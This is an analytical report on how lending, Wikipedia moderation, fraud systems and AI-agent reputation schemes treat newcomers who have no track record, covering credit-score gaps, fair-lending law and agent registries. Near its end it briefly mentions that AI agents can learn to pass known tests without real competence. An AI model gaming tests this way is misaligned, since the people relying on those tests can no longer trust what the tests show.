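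Keeping loan results private would stop lenders from poaching each other's borrowers, but it would trap newcomers in another way. *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending* (2025) models a mainstream bank and a high-interest one, where only the bank that makes a loan sees whether it is repaid. The mainstream bank therefore learns nothing when someone it refused repays the high-interest bank for years. Lenders that want the evidence could instead share both the results and the cost of the trial loans.

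### New editors on Wikipedia

Wikipedia usually publishes a newcomer's edit at once, and any other editor can revert it by restoring the earlier text. The rejected edit stays in the page's history, so researchers can later judge whether the rejection was fair, which nobody can do for a loan that a bank never made.

Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, asked volunteers to rate the first editing sessions of about 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011, with the dates hidden. The share who seemed to be acting in good faith fell from 92% in early 2005 to 80% in early 2006, then stayed fairly steady. But between early 2006 and early 2007, the share of these seemingly good-faith newcomers who had an edit reverted in their first session rose from 6.1% to 18.2%, and the share still editing at least two months later fell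 from 25.6% to 11.7%.

Among good newcomers whose edits were reverted, the share reverted with algorithmic tools rose from zero in 2006 to about 40% by 2010. Some tools were fully automatic, but most of the tool-based reverts of newcomers came from people using programs such as Huggle, which queues suspicious edits for users to reject with one click. When newcomers tried to discuss a revert, Huggle users replied 7% of the time, while editors who reverted by hand replied more than half the time.

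Good newcomers to Wikipedia whose edits a tool reverted were less likely to stay than those whose edits a person reverted by hand. Their estimated odds of staying were nearly 90% lower, but the margin of error runs from 3% to 99%. The study is also correlational. Tools may have caught the worse edits, and retention fell over the years for reasons that the reverts don't explain. If tools do drive people away, Wikipedia's editors would find it hard to notice, because someone who leaves after a mistaken revert never makes the later edits that would expose the mistake.

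*Revisiting the ‘Rise and Decline’*, a follow-up study of wikis on another host, Wikia, found the same link between more reverts and fewer newcomers staying. Those wikis had too few bots and editing tools for the study to test the software's effect.

Other research suggests that the design of the software matters. TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, studied a system on 23 Wikipedias that highlights edits likely to be damaging and leaves the decision to people. Flagging led to more reverts, especially of edits by established editors. Moderators already watched newcomers closely, so the flags mainly drew attention to bad edits by other editors. *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (2022) found little evidence that reviewing edits before publication on 17 Wikipedias changed the quantity or quality of newcomers'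 contributions, so delaying newcomers' edits may do less damage than rejecting them.

Even a correct count of reverts can mislead a system that scores newcomers. In *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026), 12,666 edits were reverted within 48 hours, but newcomers undid 1,375 of these themselves, typically about a minute after making them. People who edit more are also more likely to have at least one edit rejected, so counting any revert against a newcomer penalises the most active ones.

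### What trials cost, and how attackers respond

The main objection to trials is that somebody has to bear the losses from failures. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) limits these losses by restricting trials to people close to the approval threshold, because mistakes cause larger losses further away from it. But these trials never reach newcomers whose missing record itself puts them far below the threshold. Lenders can reach them more safely by capping the amount at risk, for example with a small first loan.

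In fraud, attackers will also exploit whatever a company lets through. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) discusses optimism and Thompson sampling as ways to learn about payments that a system would otherwise block. But the optimism rule favors unfamiliar payments, which an attacker can create by inventing accounts with unusual combinations of device, country and purchase. This tactic doesn't work against a random control group, which the same paper describes as a simple form of exploration, because the payments in it are chosen by chance.

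If a company releases one in every 100 blocked payments, an attacker can still get about 1,000 fraudulent payments through by attempting 100,000. Releasing a fixed number is safer. Suppose the company blocks 10,000 small payments from new accounts each month and releases 100 at random, none above $50. It can't lose more than $5,000 a month, however many attackers there are. If 15 of the 100 turn out to be fraudulent, it loses at most $750 and learns that about 8,500 of the blocked payments were probably honest, give or take 700.

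The result applies only to small payments, and an offender might behave well on those to earn a higher limit. Accepting new accounts freely will also attract more offenders, so the company needs to keep taking a random sample after it relaxes the rule.

Insurers have the reverse problem, because they learn the truth only about claims they investigate. Suppose 5% of claims are fraudulent among both new and established customers, and an insurer investigates 600 claims from newcomers and 60 from established customers. It will find about 30 frauds by newcomers and three by established customers, and may conclude that newcomers are ten times as risky. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that investigating only the most suspicious claims can mislead an insurer about the signs of fraud. It recommends choosing claims at random, with a probability proportional to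 the predicted risk, so that even ordinary-looking claims are sometimes checked.

A trial can also harm the newcomer. A borrower who defaults on a trial loan then has a bad credit file instead of an empty one, which may be harder to recover from. That is a reason to keep the loan small enough that the borrower can repay it, as well as the lender being able to absorb the loss.

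## Who bears the cost of the penalty

In the United States, young adults, Black and Hispanic people and residents of poor neighbourhoods are the most likely to have no credit score. A penalty for missing history therefore affects these groups most, even if every lender applies it identically. The best figures on this are still in the CFPB's original 2015 report, which uses data from December 2010. Kambara's 2025 correction covers only the country as a whole, and the CFPB has left the breakdown by group to later work.

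| Adults in December 2010 | No record | Record but no score | No score, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income neighbourhoods | almost 30% | 15% | about 45% |
| Upper-income neighbourhoods | 4% | 5% | 9% |
| Black | 15% | 13% | 28% |
| Hispanic | 15% | 12% | 27% |
| White | 9% | 7% | 16% |
| All adults, as first published | 11.0% | 8.3% | about 19% |
| All adults, as corrected in 2025 | 5.8% | 12.7% | about 18% |

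The correction makes the first two columns out of date. It cut the national share of people with no record by about half, so the group shares in the first column are too high, but nobody has published how much each should fall. The old data also left out files that held only debts in collection. If such debts are more common in poor neighbourhoods, the 2015 report probably put too few people from those neighbourhoods in the second column.

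The last column is more reliable because the correction changed the national total by less than one percentage point. By 2020 that total had fallen to about 12.5%, but the CFPB has not yet determined which groups gained.

Age matters more than anything else in the table. In the 2015 report, more than 80% of 18- and 19-year-olds had no score, against fewer than 40% of people aged 20 to 24. Most people get a score within a few years, but the racial differences appeared at every age. The report has no figures for immigrants. The closest evidence is Cookson and colleagues' finding that immigrants are less likely than others to have had a score by age 30.

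### How a neutral formula can harm a group

Suppose a lender's scorecard deducts 20 points from every applicant without a bureau score, and its applicants resemble the population of 2010. Black applicants would lose an average of 5.6 points and white applicants 3.2, even though the lender holds no data on race. Two applicants with the same file get the same score, so nobody who inspects the formula will find anything wrong with it.

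The less visible harm comes from scores being less accurate for some applicants. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied American mortgage applicants between 2009 and 2017, using TransUnion records of 50 million people. They tested VantageScore 3.0 by its AUC, the measure that Chioda and colleagues used in Mexico. The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest. They inferred race from names and addresses and used TransUnion's estimates of income. When they used what borrowers had reported on their mortgage forms instead, the income gap was about the same and the racial gap slightly smaller.

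One way Blattner and Nelson got around the problem of selective labels was to use credit bureau data. A credit bureau, unlike a mortgage lender, can still follow people after a refusal, and more than 90% of applicants had another loan or card. The researchers counted applicants as defaulters if they fell 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years of applying. Among approved applicants, this measure tracked default on the mortgage itself. It doesn't cover people with no other credit, so complete newcomers are missing from the study.

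Bank inspections offer another way to measure default among borrowers who only just qualify for a loan. Under the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, regulators regularly examine how well banks serve poorer areas, and banks lend more freely in those areas shortly before an exam. The extra borrowers are people the same banks would normally have refused, so their default rate is the number of extra defaults divided by the number of extra loans. For example, three extra defaults on ten extra loans would mean a rate of 30%. The actual rates were 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others. If lenders had held minority applicants to a stricter standard, those who only just got a loan should have defaulted less often than their white counterparts, but they did not.

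The lenders show no sign of bias here, and the formula was not the problem either. Blattner and Nelson built their own models from the records of 364,979 applicants. They tried a separate model for each group and equal weight for both groups in training, but neither did much to narrow the gap in accuracy.

VantageScore was less accurate for people with few accounts. Its AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority consumers were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Scores also worked poorly for people with a serious past default, who were again about twice as common among minority applicants. Differences in what the files contained (few accounts, past defaults, only one kind of loan) explained 46% to 53% of the gap in accuracy between minority and other consumers, so thin files alone must explain less than that.

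The remaining half was concentrated among people with clean files, whose first default was harder to predict. Adding payday-loan records didn't help. Blattner and Nelson suspect the cause is less steady income. If so, a longer credit history would not fix this part.

Their result for thin files seems to conflict with the Federal Reserve Board's finding that its model worked best on such files. This is probably because the people with thin files in the Board's data were a more mixed group than mortgage applicants, and so easier to rank.

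### Why a noisy score hurts most when the cut-off is strict

In an invented example, two groups each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 800 would repay and 200 would default. A score marks each applicant "strong" or "weak". In the first group, it marks 90% of those who would repay as strong and 90% of those who would default as weak. In the second group, both figures are 70%.

In the first group, 740 people are marked strong and 97% of them would repay, compared with 31% of those marked weak. In the second, 620 people are marked strong and 90% of them would repay, compared with 63% of those marked weak. The lender learns less from the noisy score, so its estimates stay closer to the average of 80%.

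| Repayment rate the lender requires | Good applicants refused, precise score | Good applicants refused, noisy score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80 of 800 | 800 of 800 |
| 85% | 80 of 800 | 240 of 800 |
| 60% | 80 of 800 | 0 of 800 |

A noisy score can't give applicants the strong evidence they need to rise above the average and meet a strict cut-off, but it protects them when the cut-off is lenient, because the lender can't confidently identify the bad risks and accepts everyone. In the extreme case of a newcomer with no score, the lender's estimate stays at 80%, which is too low for the two higher cut-offs but high enough for the lowest.

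In the table, the lender knows that the second group's scores are less reliable. A lender who didn't know this, or who couldn't legally consider group membership, would accept everyone marked strong. That lender would refuse 240 good applicants from the second group and 80 from the first, and accept 60 defaulters from the second group and 20 from the first.

American mortgage lending is closer to the strict end for disadvantaged groups. Blattner and Nelson report that lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and a similar share of low-income applicants, compared with more than half of everyone else. In their model of the mortgage market, the standard deviation of the random error in scores is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants. Making scores equally precise in that model would close up to half of the approval gap. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants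 would go to creditworthy people who had been wrongly refused.

That figure depends on a simulation that assumes lenders compete perfectly and the missing information has been found. If unsteady incomes cause half of the gap in accuracy, no credit bureau can achieve equal precision. The estimates are also less certain for low-income applicants than for minority applicants, because the bank exams had a less clear effect on lending to low-income applicants.

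Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) are more hopeful about better models. In *Credit Scores*, they compared a widely used American score with a machine-learning model of default and found that the score misclassified many borrowers, especially those with low scores. The new model was more accurate for young, low-income and minority borrowers because it handled poor data better, and these groups moved up in the ranking as a result.

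This seems to conflict with Blattner and Nelson's claim that better prediction technology can't solve the problem, but the two studies measure different things. Blattner and Nelson asked whether a better model narrows the gap in accuracy between groups. A model's accuracy can improve by the same amount for young borrowers and everyone else, which leaves the gap unchanged. That improvement can still help a creditworthy applicant whom the old score put just below the cut-off.

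### What a disparate-impact claim requires

In law, a neutral rule has a disparate impact when it falls more heavily on a protected group. An applicant who brings a claim has to show that a lender's practice has this effect. The lender then has to show that the practice serves a legitimate business need. If it does, the applicant can still win by pointing to an alternative that meets the need equally well and does less harm.

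Black and Hispanic applicants should find it fairly easy to show that the penalty affects them disproportionately, because they lack credit scores more often, though a court would want figures for the lender's own applicants. Young adults have a much weaker case, because American rules let a statistically sound scoring system use age directly, provided that it doesn't mark down people aged 62 or over. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, the main federal law against discrimination in lending, protects national origin but doesn't list immigration status, so a recent immigrant has to base a claim on national origin.

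The lender's defence is good when length of history is one factor among many, since the Federal Reserve Board's tests are evidence that length of history is more than a stand-in for youth. The defence is weaker when a lender refuses everyone without a file, because a lender that has always done so has no repayment records to show that these people default more often.

Length of history helps to predict default, so simply deleting it is a poor alternative. Adding rent payments or bank transactions is more promising, as is a better model of the kind Albanesi and Vamossy tested. Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022), in *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All*, tried separate cut-offs for lower-income areas. These let in more people who would repay but also more who would default, so a lender could object that the alternative doesn't meet its need equally well. A separate cut-off for each race would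 be intentional discrimination. The applicant also needs the lender's data to test any of these options, which is a serious obstacle.

On this reasoning, a legal challenge would probably fail against a score that counts length of history, but might succeed against a rule that automatically rejects everyone without a score.

### American credit rules since July 2026

For almost fifty years, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, recognised disparate impact claims under the name "effects test". Its official commentary noted that applicants could challenge even neutral factors in a credit scoring system. The CFPB proposed to drop the test in November 2025, received about 64,500 comments, and adopted its proposal unchanged on 22 April 2026. The new rule took effect on 21 July. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the CFPB had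 already stopped using disparate impact when it supervised lenders or took action against them.

The dispute is over whether the Act allows claims based on the effects of a lender's practices, a question the Supreme Court has never decided. In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB argues that it doesn't, because the text forbids discrimination without mentioning effects, unlike other statutes under which the Court has allowed such claims. However, a 1976 Senate report stated that courts and agencies could consider effects as well as motives, and the original regulation relied on that legislative history.

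Two lawsuits challenge the change. Fair-lending groups and two firms that work on discrimination testing sued in Washington in May 2026. They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case proceeds (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). The last brief is due on 12 January 2027, and the losing side will probably appeal. The National Urban League and an association of community developers filed the other case in Massachusetts on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organisations that represent them.

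Until a court decides otherwise, lenders must follow the new rule. Applicants can still argue that the Act itself covers effects, but they can no longer cite the regulation in support. Intentional discrimination remains illegal.

The change matters most for the kinds of credit people start with. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) lists credit cards, car finance and personal loans among the areas the rule affects most. Home loans come under a separate law, the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact claims under it in 2015. An applicant can therefore still bring such a claim against a mortgage lender, though usually years after the refusals that left their file thin. They have lost the federal regulation that supported a similar challenge to the policy of a first card issuer.

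In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed to repeal its disparate impact regulations and leave the standards to the courts, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026). The repeal would not overturn the Supreme Court's ruling, but claimants would lose the settled test that the regulations provide.

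State law fills part of the gap. Some states, including New Jersey, recognise disparate impact in their own anti-discrimination laws. Smith (2026) reports in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* that 14 state attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026 affirming that they would keep enforcing civil-rights protections in lending, housing and jobs. A newcomer's legal position may therefore depend on their state.

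The CFPB's rule also narrows special purpose credit programmes, which let lenders offer loans on easier terms to groups that would otherwise struggle to get them. Lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies. But a lender can still open a programme to anyone who has no credit file, because having no credit history is not a protected characteristic. Such a programme would reach many of the same people.

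### Britain and the European Union

British law has kept the doctrine, which it calls indirect discrimination. Under the Equality Act 2010, a practice that puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The Act defines race to include nationality, so a migrant turned down for having a short British credit file has a clearer argument than one in the United States. The lender can reply that credit history predicts repayment, and the question is then whether a flat refusal was proportionate when bank statements were available. An 18-year-old has a weaker case because the law gives financial companies an exception for age.

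EU directives from 2000 and 2004 prohibit unjustified indirect discrimination by ethnic origin and sex in access to services, but there is no equivalent for age. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive bars lenders from discriminating against legal EU residents because of their nationality or place of residence, but allows different conditions that objective criteria justify. The rules are too new for courts to have decided whether a missing local credit file is such a criterion.

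### Blocked accounts and blocked payments

Far less is known about people whom fraud and account systems wrongly shut out. New and foreign users probably suffer more of these errors. A common check compares the country of a shopper's payment card with the country of their internet connection, and a student who has moved abroad and still uses a card from home will fail it. The student probably also has a new address, a new phone number and a new account with the shop, and together these may look like signs of a stolen card.

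The companies don't publish false-positive rates by account age or by the user's country of origin, and there is no full count of the honest people whose accounts they have closed.

Successful appeals can give a misleading picture of which users a platform wrongly blocks most often. Suppose a platform wrongly blocks 1,000 new users and 200 established ones. Half of the established users appeal because they could lose contacts, money or years of work, but only 5% of the new users appeal because they have little to lose. If the platform corrects every mistake that somebody appeals, it will record 100 errors against established users and 50 against new ones, even though it made five times as many errors against new users.

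European platform rules have produced somewhat more data. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users a reason when they suspend an account for breaking the rules, and to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. The largest platforms must report these indicators by language, which is at best a rough guide to how foreign users fare. The public database of suspension reasons records whether an account was private or commercial, but not how old it was.

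## How identity and reputation schemes treat new AI agents

Unlike the person described in a credit file, an AI agent has several parts, and each can have its own history. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, describes an agent as a language model, a harness (the program that turns the model's output into actions and feeds back the results) and a scaffold (extra software such as tools and memory). Outsiders seldom see any of these parts. They see a public key (a number for checking signatures the agent makes with a matching secret key) and sometimes the name of the agent's principal (the person or organisation it acts for).

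### Whose history counts

Many reputation schemes attach an agent's record to its key or to an identifier that the key controls. Suppose an agent has completed 1,000 tasks under one key, 980 of them successfully, and its developer then switches to a cheaper model that fails one task in five. After 50 more tasks the record still shows 97% success, and the new model has to complete about 800 tasks before the figure drops to 90%. Another developer then launches an agent with the original model, the same software and a new key. Its record is empty, though the model may have completed millions of tasks elsewhere. Customers who rely on these records will trust the first agent too much and the second too little.

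The model, the software around it and the type of task help predict whether an agent can do a job. The principal's history is a better guide to whether someone set the agent up honestly and will pay for any damage. The key's history shows only that its holder has signed things before.

In the *ERC-8004* discussion thread, where people debate a proposed registry for agents, an AI developer pointed out that an agent's signature does not include its language model, although agents behave very differently with different models. Another participant replied that services that depend on a particular model should use checks that can verify it, and that the rest can rely on reputation.

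*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should link its operator, web address, model or software version, payment authority, permitted tasks and past behaviour. If a record listed the version, customers could discount ratings from before the last change. Wiping the record at every update would make every agent a newcomer several times a year and discourage developers from fixing faults. A compromise is to use the old version's record as the prior for the new one and give it modest weight. In the example above, if the first 1,000 tasks counted as only 20, the estimated failure rate after 50 tasks with the cheaper model would be about 15%, compared with 3% on the full record and a true rate of 20%.

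An experienced agent can also be new to a particular kind of work. In *AgentReputation*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose a separate record for each type of task. In their example, one agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with 92% success, and a newer one has completed 50 debugging tasks and 30 expert-reviewed security audits. For an audit of software that controls $10 million, their system ignores the debugging records and ranks the newer agent higher. Separate records are fairer to specialists, but they leave more records empty, since every agent starts with no history in each field.

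Principals can also lose records they earned. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* comes from a developer who runs one agent on three blockchains (public ledgers that no single company controls). The agent has three unrelated identities, each with its own score. Elsewhere in the *ERC-8004* thread, a participant describes companies whose payments a regulated custodian signs for them. The payment history builds up under the custodian's key, so a company that changes custodian loses its history.

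### ERC-8004 and its three registries

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a standard for listing agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains. The first draft appeared in August 2025, and the registries went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports about 173,000 registered agents on three blockchains by 13 May.

The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token that points to a registration file. Owners write the file themselves, and it can contain the agent's name, a description, its web addresses and the kinds of trust evidence it supports. They can also register an empty entry and fill it in later, change the file while keeping the same number, or sell the token. Selling clears the payment address, but the ratings are tied to the agent's number and pass to the buyer.

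The reputation registry stores numerical ratings from customers, each with up to two labels for what it measures. An agent's owner and operators can't rate it, but any other address can. An earlier revision on Ethereum's standards site required the agent to authorise each customer before they could leave a rating. In that revision, the summary function returned the number of ratings along with the average. A count of zero distinguishes an unrated agent from a badly rated one, as long as customers look at the count.

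The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. Other parties can rerun a job with money at stake, a cryptographic proof can confirm that a given model produced the output, or secure hardware can verify the software. These checks would help new agents most, because they test the work itself and don't require a track record. But Xiong and colleagues found no working validation registry on any main blockchain during their study.

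A new agent under ERC-8004 starts with a file written by its owner and an empty list of ratings. The file is weak evidence because so many registrations are placeholders. Overall, only about 7% of agents had a valid file and at least one working address (3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base). An honest newcomer can stand out from most of the registry by being reachable.

Only about one agent in five had any rating, so having none is normal and is weak evidence about how an agent behaves. Ratings are also easy to fake, and Xiong and colleagues recommend that each one refer to a payment or a completed task. That would make the record more reliable, but a new agent would need a real customer before it could get its first rating.

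Others are trying to fill the gap with evidence that doesn't depend on customers. Ethereum's ERC-8126, a companion standard, combines five kinds of security verification into a risk score from 0 to 100, which a new agent could obtain before its first job. AgentBond lets an agent lock up money that goes to the client if the agent fails. A two-person team described it in the forum thread and has deployed it on a test network.

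### Signatures, names and permissions

Other schemes identify the operator without using the agent's record. In signed agent traffic, an agent attaches a digital signature to each request it sends to a website, and the site can check which operator the signature belongs to. A new agent from a known operator can sign its first request.

Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* tells merchants how to recognise "Visa-approved" agents by their signatures, so a shop that has never dealt with an agent can rely on Visa's judgment of it. A new agent without that approval has nothing equivalent to show. When Visa (2025) announced the protocol, it cited a 4,700% rise in AI-driven traffic to American retail sites. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, explains that most of this growth was people following links from AI services while researching products. Few agents were buying things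 by themselves, so few could yet have been turned away at a checkout.

Naming schemes let an agent keep one identity when its keys change. *ERC-8107* (Bryan, 2025) proposes a trust registry for agents with names in the Ethereum Name Service, which work much like web domains. The owner of one name can endorse another with full or marginal trust. An agent passes a gate if a chain of endorsements connects it to the gatekeeper and every link meets the gate's minimum trust level. The registry records "Unknown" for names nobody has endorsed and "None" for withdrawn endorsements, and has a separate flag for refusing to rely on an agent at all. But an unknown agent fails the gate just as an agent with a withdrawn endorsement does, so the distinction makes the record more precise without helping new agents get through.

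A company with a trusted name can create a name for its new agent and endorse it the same day, which a developer who knows nobody in the network can't do. Someone can also buy a trusted name and inherit the endorsements that point to it. To limit this, Bryan recommends that endorsements for high-stakes uses expire within 90 days.

Loosemore, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, uses "know your agent" for a set of checks that services can run on each important request:

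- Who runs the agent? The operator's digital signature shows this.
- What did the person allow? The permission must cover this exact action and still be valid.
- Is the action within the service's own limits? These include spending caps and a fresh confirmation from the person before anything unusual or irreversible.

After a successful request, the service sends the person a receipt so that they can challenge or undo what the agent did. A new agent can pass all three checks because none of them requires a track record. For example, an unknown agent can place a £30 grocery order if its operator has signed the request, its principal has allowed up to £50, and the shop caps such orders at £100.

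| Scheme | What a new agent can show on day one | What could still shut it out |
|---|---|---|
| ERC-8004 | A file its owner wrote | No ratings, and no working validation registry as of May 2026 |
| Signed traffic | Its operator's signature | An operator the site doesn't know |
| Visa's protocol | A signature that marks it as approved | No approval from Visa |
| ERC-8107 | A name, and any endorsements of it | No chain of endorsements to the gatekeeper |
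| "Know your agent" | Its operator's signature and its principal's permission | No signature, or a request outside the limits |

The first check in Loosemore's scheme refuses any agent without a recognised signature, but it can miss agents that work inside the user's own browser or phone, because they look to the service like ordinary logged-in customers. An honest small developer's agent is therefore refused if it declares itself without a recognised signature, but could get in by not declaring itself. For this reason, Loosemore wants caps, confirmations and receipts on important actions, whoever seems to be taking them. Those limits also make it less necessary to refuse unsigned agents.

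### Where ranking designs put a newcomer

A customer with hundreds of agents to choose from also needs a ranking. Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, propose AgentRank-UC, which scores agents on usage (how often other agents call on them) and competence (how well those calls go). The method adapts PageRank, Google's original formula for ranking web pages:

x = α Pᵀx + (1 − α) v

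y = β Qᵀy + (1 − β) w

r = normalise( xᵖ × y¹⁻ᵖ )

Here x and y are the lists of usage and competence scores, and r is the final ranking. P contains the share of each agent's calls that goes to every other agent, and Q contains the same shares with calls weighted by how well they went. The lists v and w are priors, which add to the scores regardless of calls. The numbers α and β set how much of a score comes from calls, and p sets the balance between usage and competence.

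An agent that nobody has called gets nothing from the first term but keeps its share of the second. Suppose there are 1,000 agents with equal priors, and α and β are both 0.85. The average score is 0.001, and the newcomer gets at least 0.15 × 0.001 = 0.00015, or 15% of the average. The newcomer's score is higher if many agents have never called others, because the method spreads those agents' scores over all agents.

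Krishanamachari and Rajesh present this as a guarantee that newcomers stay visible. With equal priors, though, a newcomer ranks below every agent that has ever had a call, including one that failed every task. Every call raises an agent's usage score, and even a failed call slightly raises its competence score, so both scores rise above the 15% floor. A customer who looks at the top 20 will never see the new agent unless the marketplace adds a separate penalty or deliberately shows some newcomers.

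The marketplace can change this by giving a larger prior to agents with verified identities, certificates or good test results. If it gave a certified newcomer ten times the average prior in both lists, the newcomer would start at about 1.5 times the average score without having done any work. The design also limits the influence of new identifiers at first and raises it over several reporting periods, unless the agent has put up a stake or runs on attested hardware. Krishanamachari and Rajesh suggest hourly periods within marketplaces and daily ones elsewhere, so this probation could be as short as a few hours or days.

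*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, which combines an agent's ERC-8004 ratings from several blockchains, penalizes newcomers more explicitly. An agent can get up to 7,000 of 10,000 points for its average rating. The formula halves these points if the agent has only one rating, and the reduction gradually shrinks as ratings accumulate, disappearing at 1,024 ratings. The formula then adds 500 points for each blockchain on which the agent has a record, up to 2,000.

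An agent with one perfect rating therefore scores 4,000. An agent that averages 60 out of 100 over 1,024 ratings on four blockchains scores 6,200. In the proposal's example, a financial service admits only agents with at least 7,000 points. To reach that score, an agent with perfect ratings would need about 380 on one blockchain, but about 20 if it had a record on four. (If the software rounds the logarithm down, the figures are 512 and 32.) This favours developers with the time and money to run an agent on several blockchains.

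### Endorsers and first customers

RepuLink, which Wu and Konstantinidis (2026), in *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation*, designed for distributed networks in general, takes a newcomer's starting score from the members who endorse it:

starting score = (1 − α) × sum over endorsers of (share of the endorser's backing × the endorser's own score)

In this formula, α is the weight given to interactions, as opposed to endorsements. If α is 0.5 and the newcomer's only endorser has a score of 0.02 and divides its backing equally among five members, the newcomer starts at 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.002. In a network of 1,000 members, that is twice the average. With an obscure endorser that has a score of 0.0005, the newcomer would start at a twentieth of the average. With no endorser, it would start at zero, the same score as an unendorsed member that has received only bad feedback.

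If an endorsed newcomer behaves badly, RepuLink lowers the endorser's score and then, by less at each step, the scores of those who endorsed the endorser. With a discount factor of 0.5 and backing split equally five ways, the penalty at each further step is a tenth of the one before. Endorsers gain when a member they backed does well, which gives them a reason to help good newcomers, but members with a long run of good feedback are safer to endorse. Backing a newcomer also dilutes the endorser's other endorsements. A member that backs four others equally would cut each one's share from 25% to 20% by adding a fifth.

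*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), from the research arm of the digital-payments company Circle, describes a system that bases ratings on payments instead of endorsements. The system starts with the providers a buyer already pays, finds other buyers who pay the same providers, and rates whatever else those buyers have paid for. If your agent and mine both buy weather data from one service, and mine also pays a translation service, yours can get a rating for the translator. An attacker can't raise a rating by inventing buyers unless those buyers spend real money with providers that the buyer seeking the rating trusts.

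A new provider stays unrated until someone in that circle pays it, so its first customer has to buy without a rating. If that customer uses the same popular service as 500 other buyers, one purchase can put the new provider on 500 lists, though near the bottom if the payment is small. A purchase by a customer with unusual tastes may not put it on any.

New buyers have a similar problem, because the system can't rate anything for a buyer who has never paid anyone. A single payment solves this, and Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start from a curated list of providers, which means the curators decide which providers get those first sales.

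Anduin's test results can't show how well it finds good new providers, because Ramji and colleagues tested it on 813 buyers who went on to pay an established provider for the first time, meaning one with at least two previous buyers. In the main comparison, the most accurate version ranked the buyer's actual choice first for 23.6% of buyers, while a simple count of past buyers did so for 3.7%. In the version with a 90-day window, the average buyer's list held 381 of the 3,649 established providers, and about one buyer in eleven chose a provider that was not on their list.

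Anduin also infers quality from payments without measuring buyers' satisfaction. A provider that took one payment each from several disappointed customers can have a rating while an honest newcomer has none. In about half of the buyer–provider pairs in the data, the buyer had paid only once. So under AgentRank-UC with equal priors, RepuLink without an endorser, and Anduin, a newcomer starts no higher than some agents that have served people badly. This low start discourages people from abandoning a bad record and starting over, but it also disadvantages honest newcomers.

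### The newcomers behind the agents

A refused borrower may lose a home or a car, but a refused AI agent loses nothing unless it has interests of its own that deserve weight, and its principal can replace it the same day. The people treated unfairly are mainly developers who have no established business and the customers who rely on them.

Suppose a large bank and a student release agents with the same model and software on the same day. The bank can sign requests with a key that websites already know, apply to card networks as an existing partner, endorse the agent from its own trusted name, ask business partners to back it, and pay for certification. The student can only write a registration file. The agents are equally new and competent, but the schemes would rank the bank's agent higher because of the bank's resources and connections.

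Some of that advantage is reasonable. If the bank's agent loses a customer's money, the customer knows whom to sue and can expect the bank to be able to pay. This is a good reason to let the agent handle larger sums, but a poor one for ranking it higher at summarising documents, where the main risk is a bad summary and the customer can check the result.

Judging agents by their principals also means that a mistake hurts small developers more. One failure adds 0.01 percentage points to the failure rate of a firm with 10,000 tasks, but a student who fails one of their first ten tasks has a failure rate of 10%. As with people who have thin credit files, the remedy is to start from a sensible prior and show how little evidence there is.

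Refusing unknown agents also harms their users. A woman who has been a shop's customer for ten years might use an agent from a two-person company that the shop has never heard of. If the shop looks only at the agent's record, it refuses her order as if she were a stranger. If it checks that she authorized the agent, as Loosemore proposes, it can rely on her ten years as a customer and cap what the agent may spend. A new customer using an unknown agent needs to offer some other assurance, such as a deposit or a personhood credential.

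Unlike human newcomers, new agents can be tested quickly before anyone trusts them. A lender can't watch a borrower repay a mortgage before making the loan, but a marketplace can give a new agent 200 sample tasks in an hour. Chishti and colleagues list demonstration tasks among the options for newcomers, along with sandboxed work and higher stakes, and say that researchers have yet to find the right balance. They also warn that agents can learn to pass known tests without real competence, so the marketplace would have to keep changing the tasks. If the marketplace pays for the tests, they cost the student no more than the bank. Higher stakes would be harder for the student to meet, because the bank already has the money.

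## Can a track record be trusted when identities are cheap?

Ranking schemes for AI agents place a newcomer below most agents with a record, on the assumption that offenders can't easily get a good one. That assumption fails if they can buy or fake one. Suppose all 1,400 offenders in the invented pool of 10,000 applicants buy old accounts with clean histories. The 8,600 applicants who still have no history are all true newcomers, and 2% of their transactions go wrong. Among the 91,400 customers who now look established, the share of transactions that go wrong rises from 3% to 4%. A system that still penalised missing history would favour the riskier group.

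### Old accounts for sale

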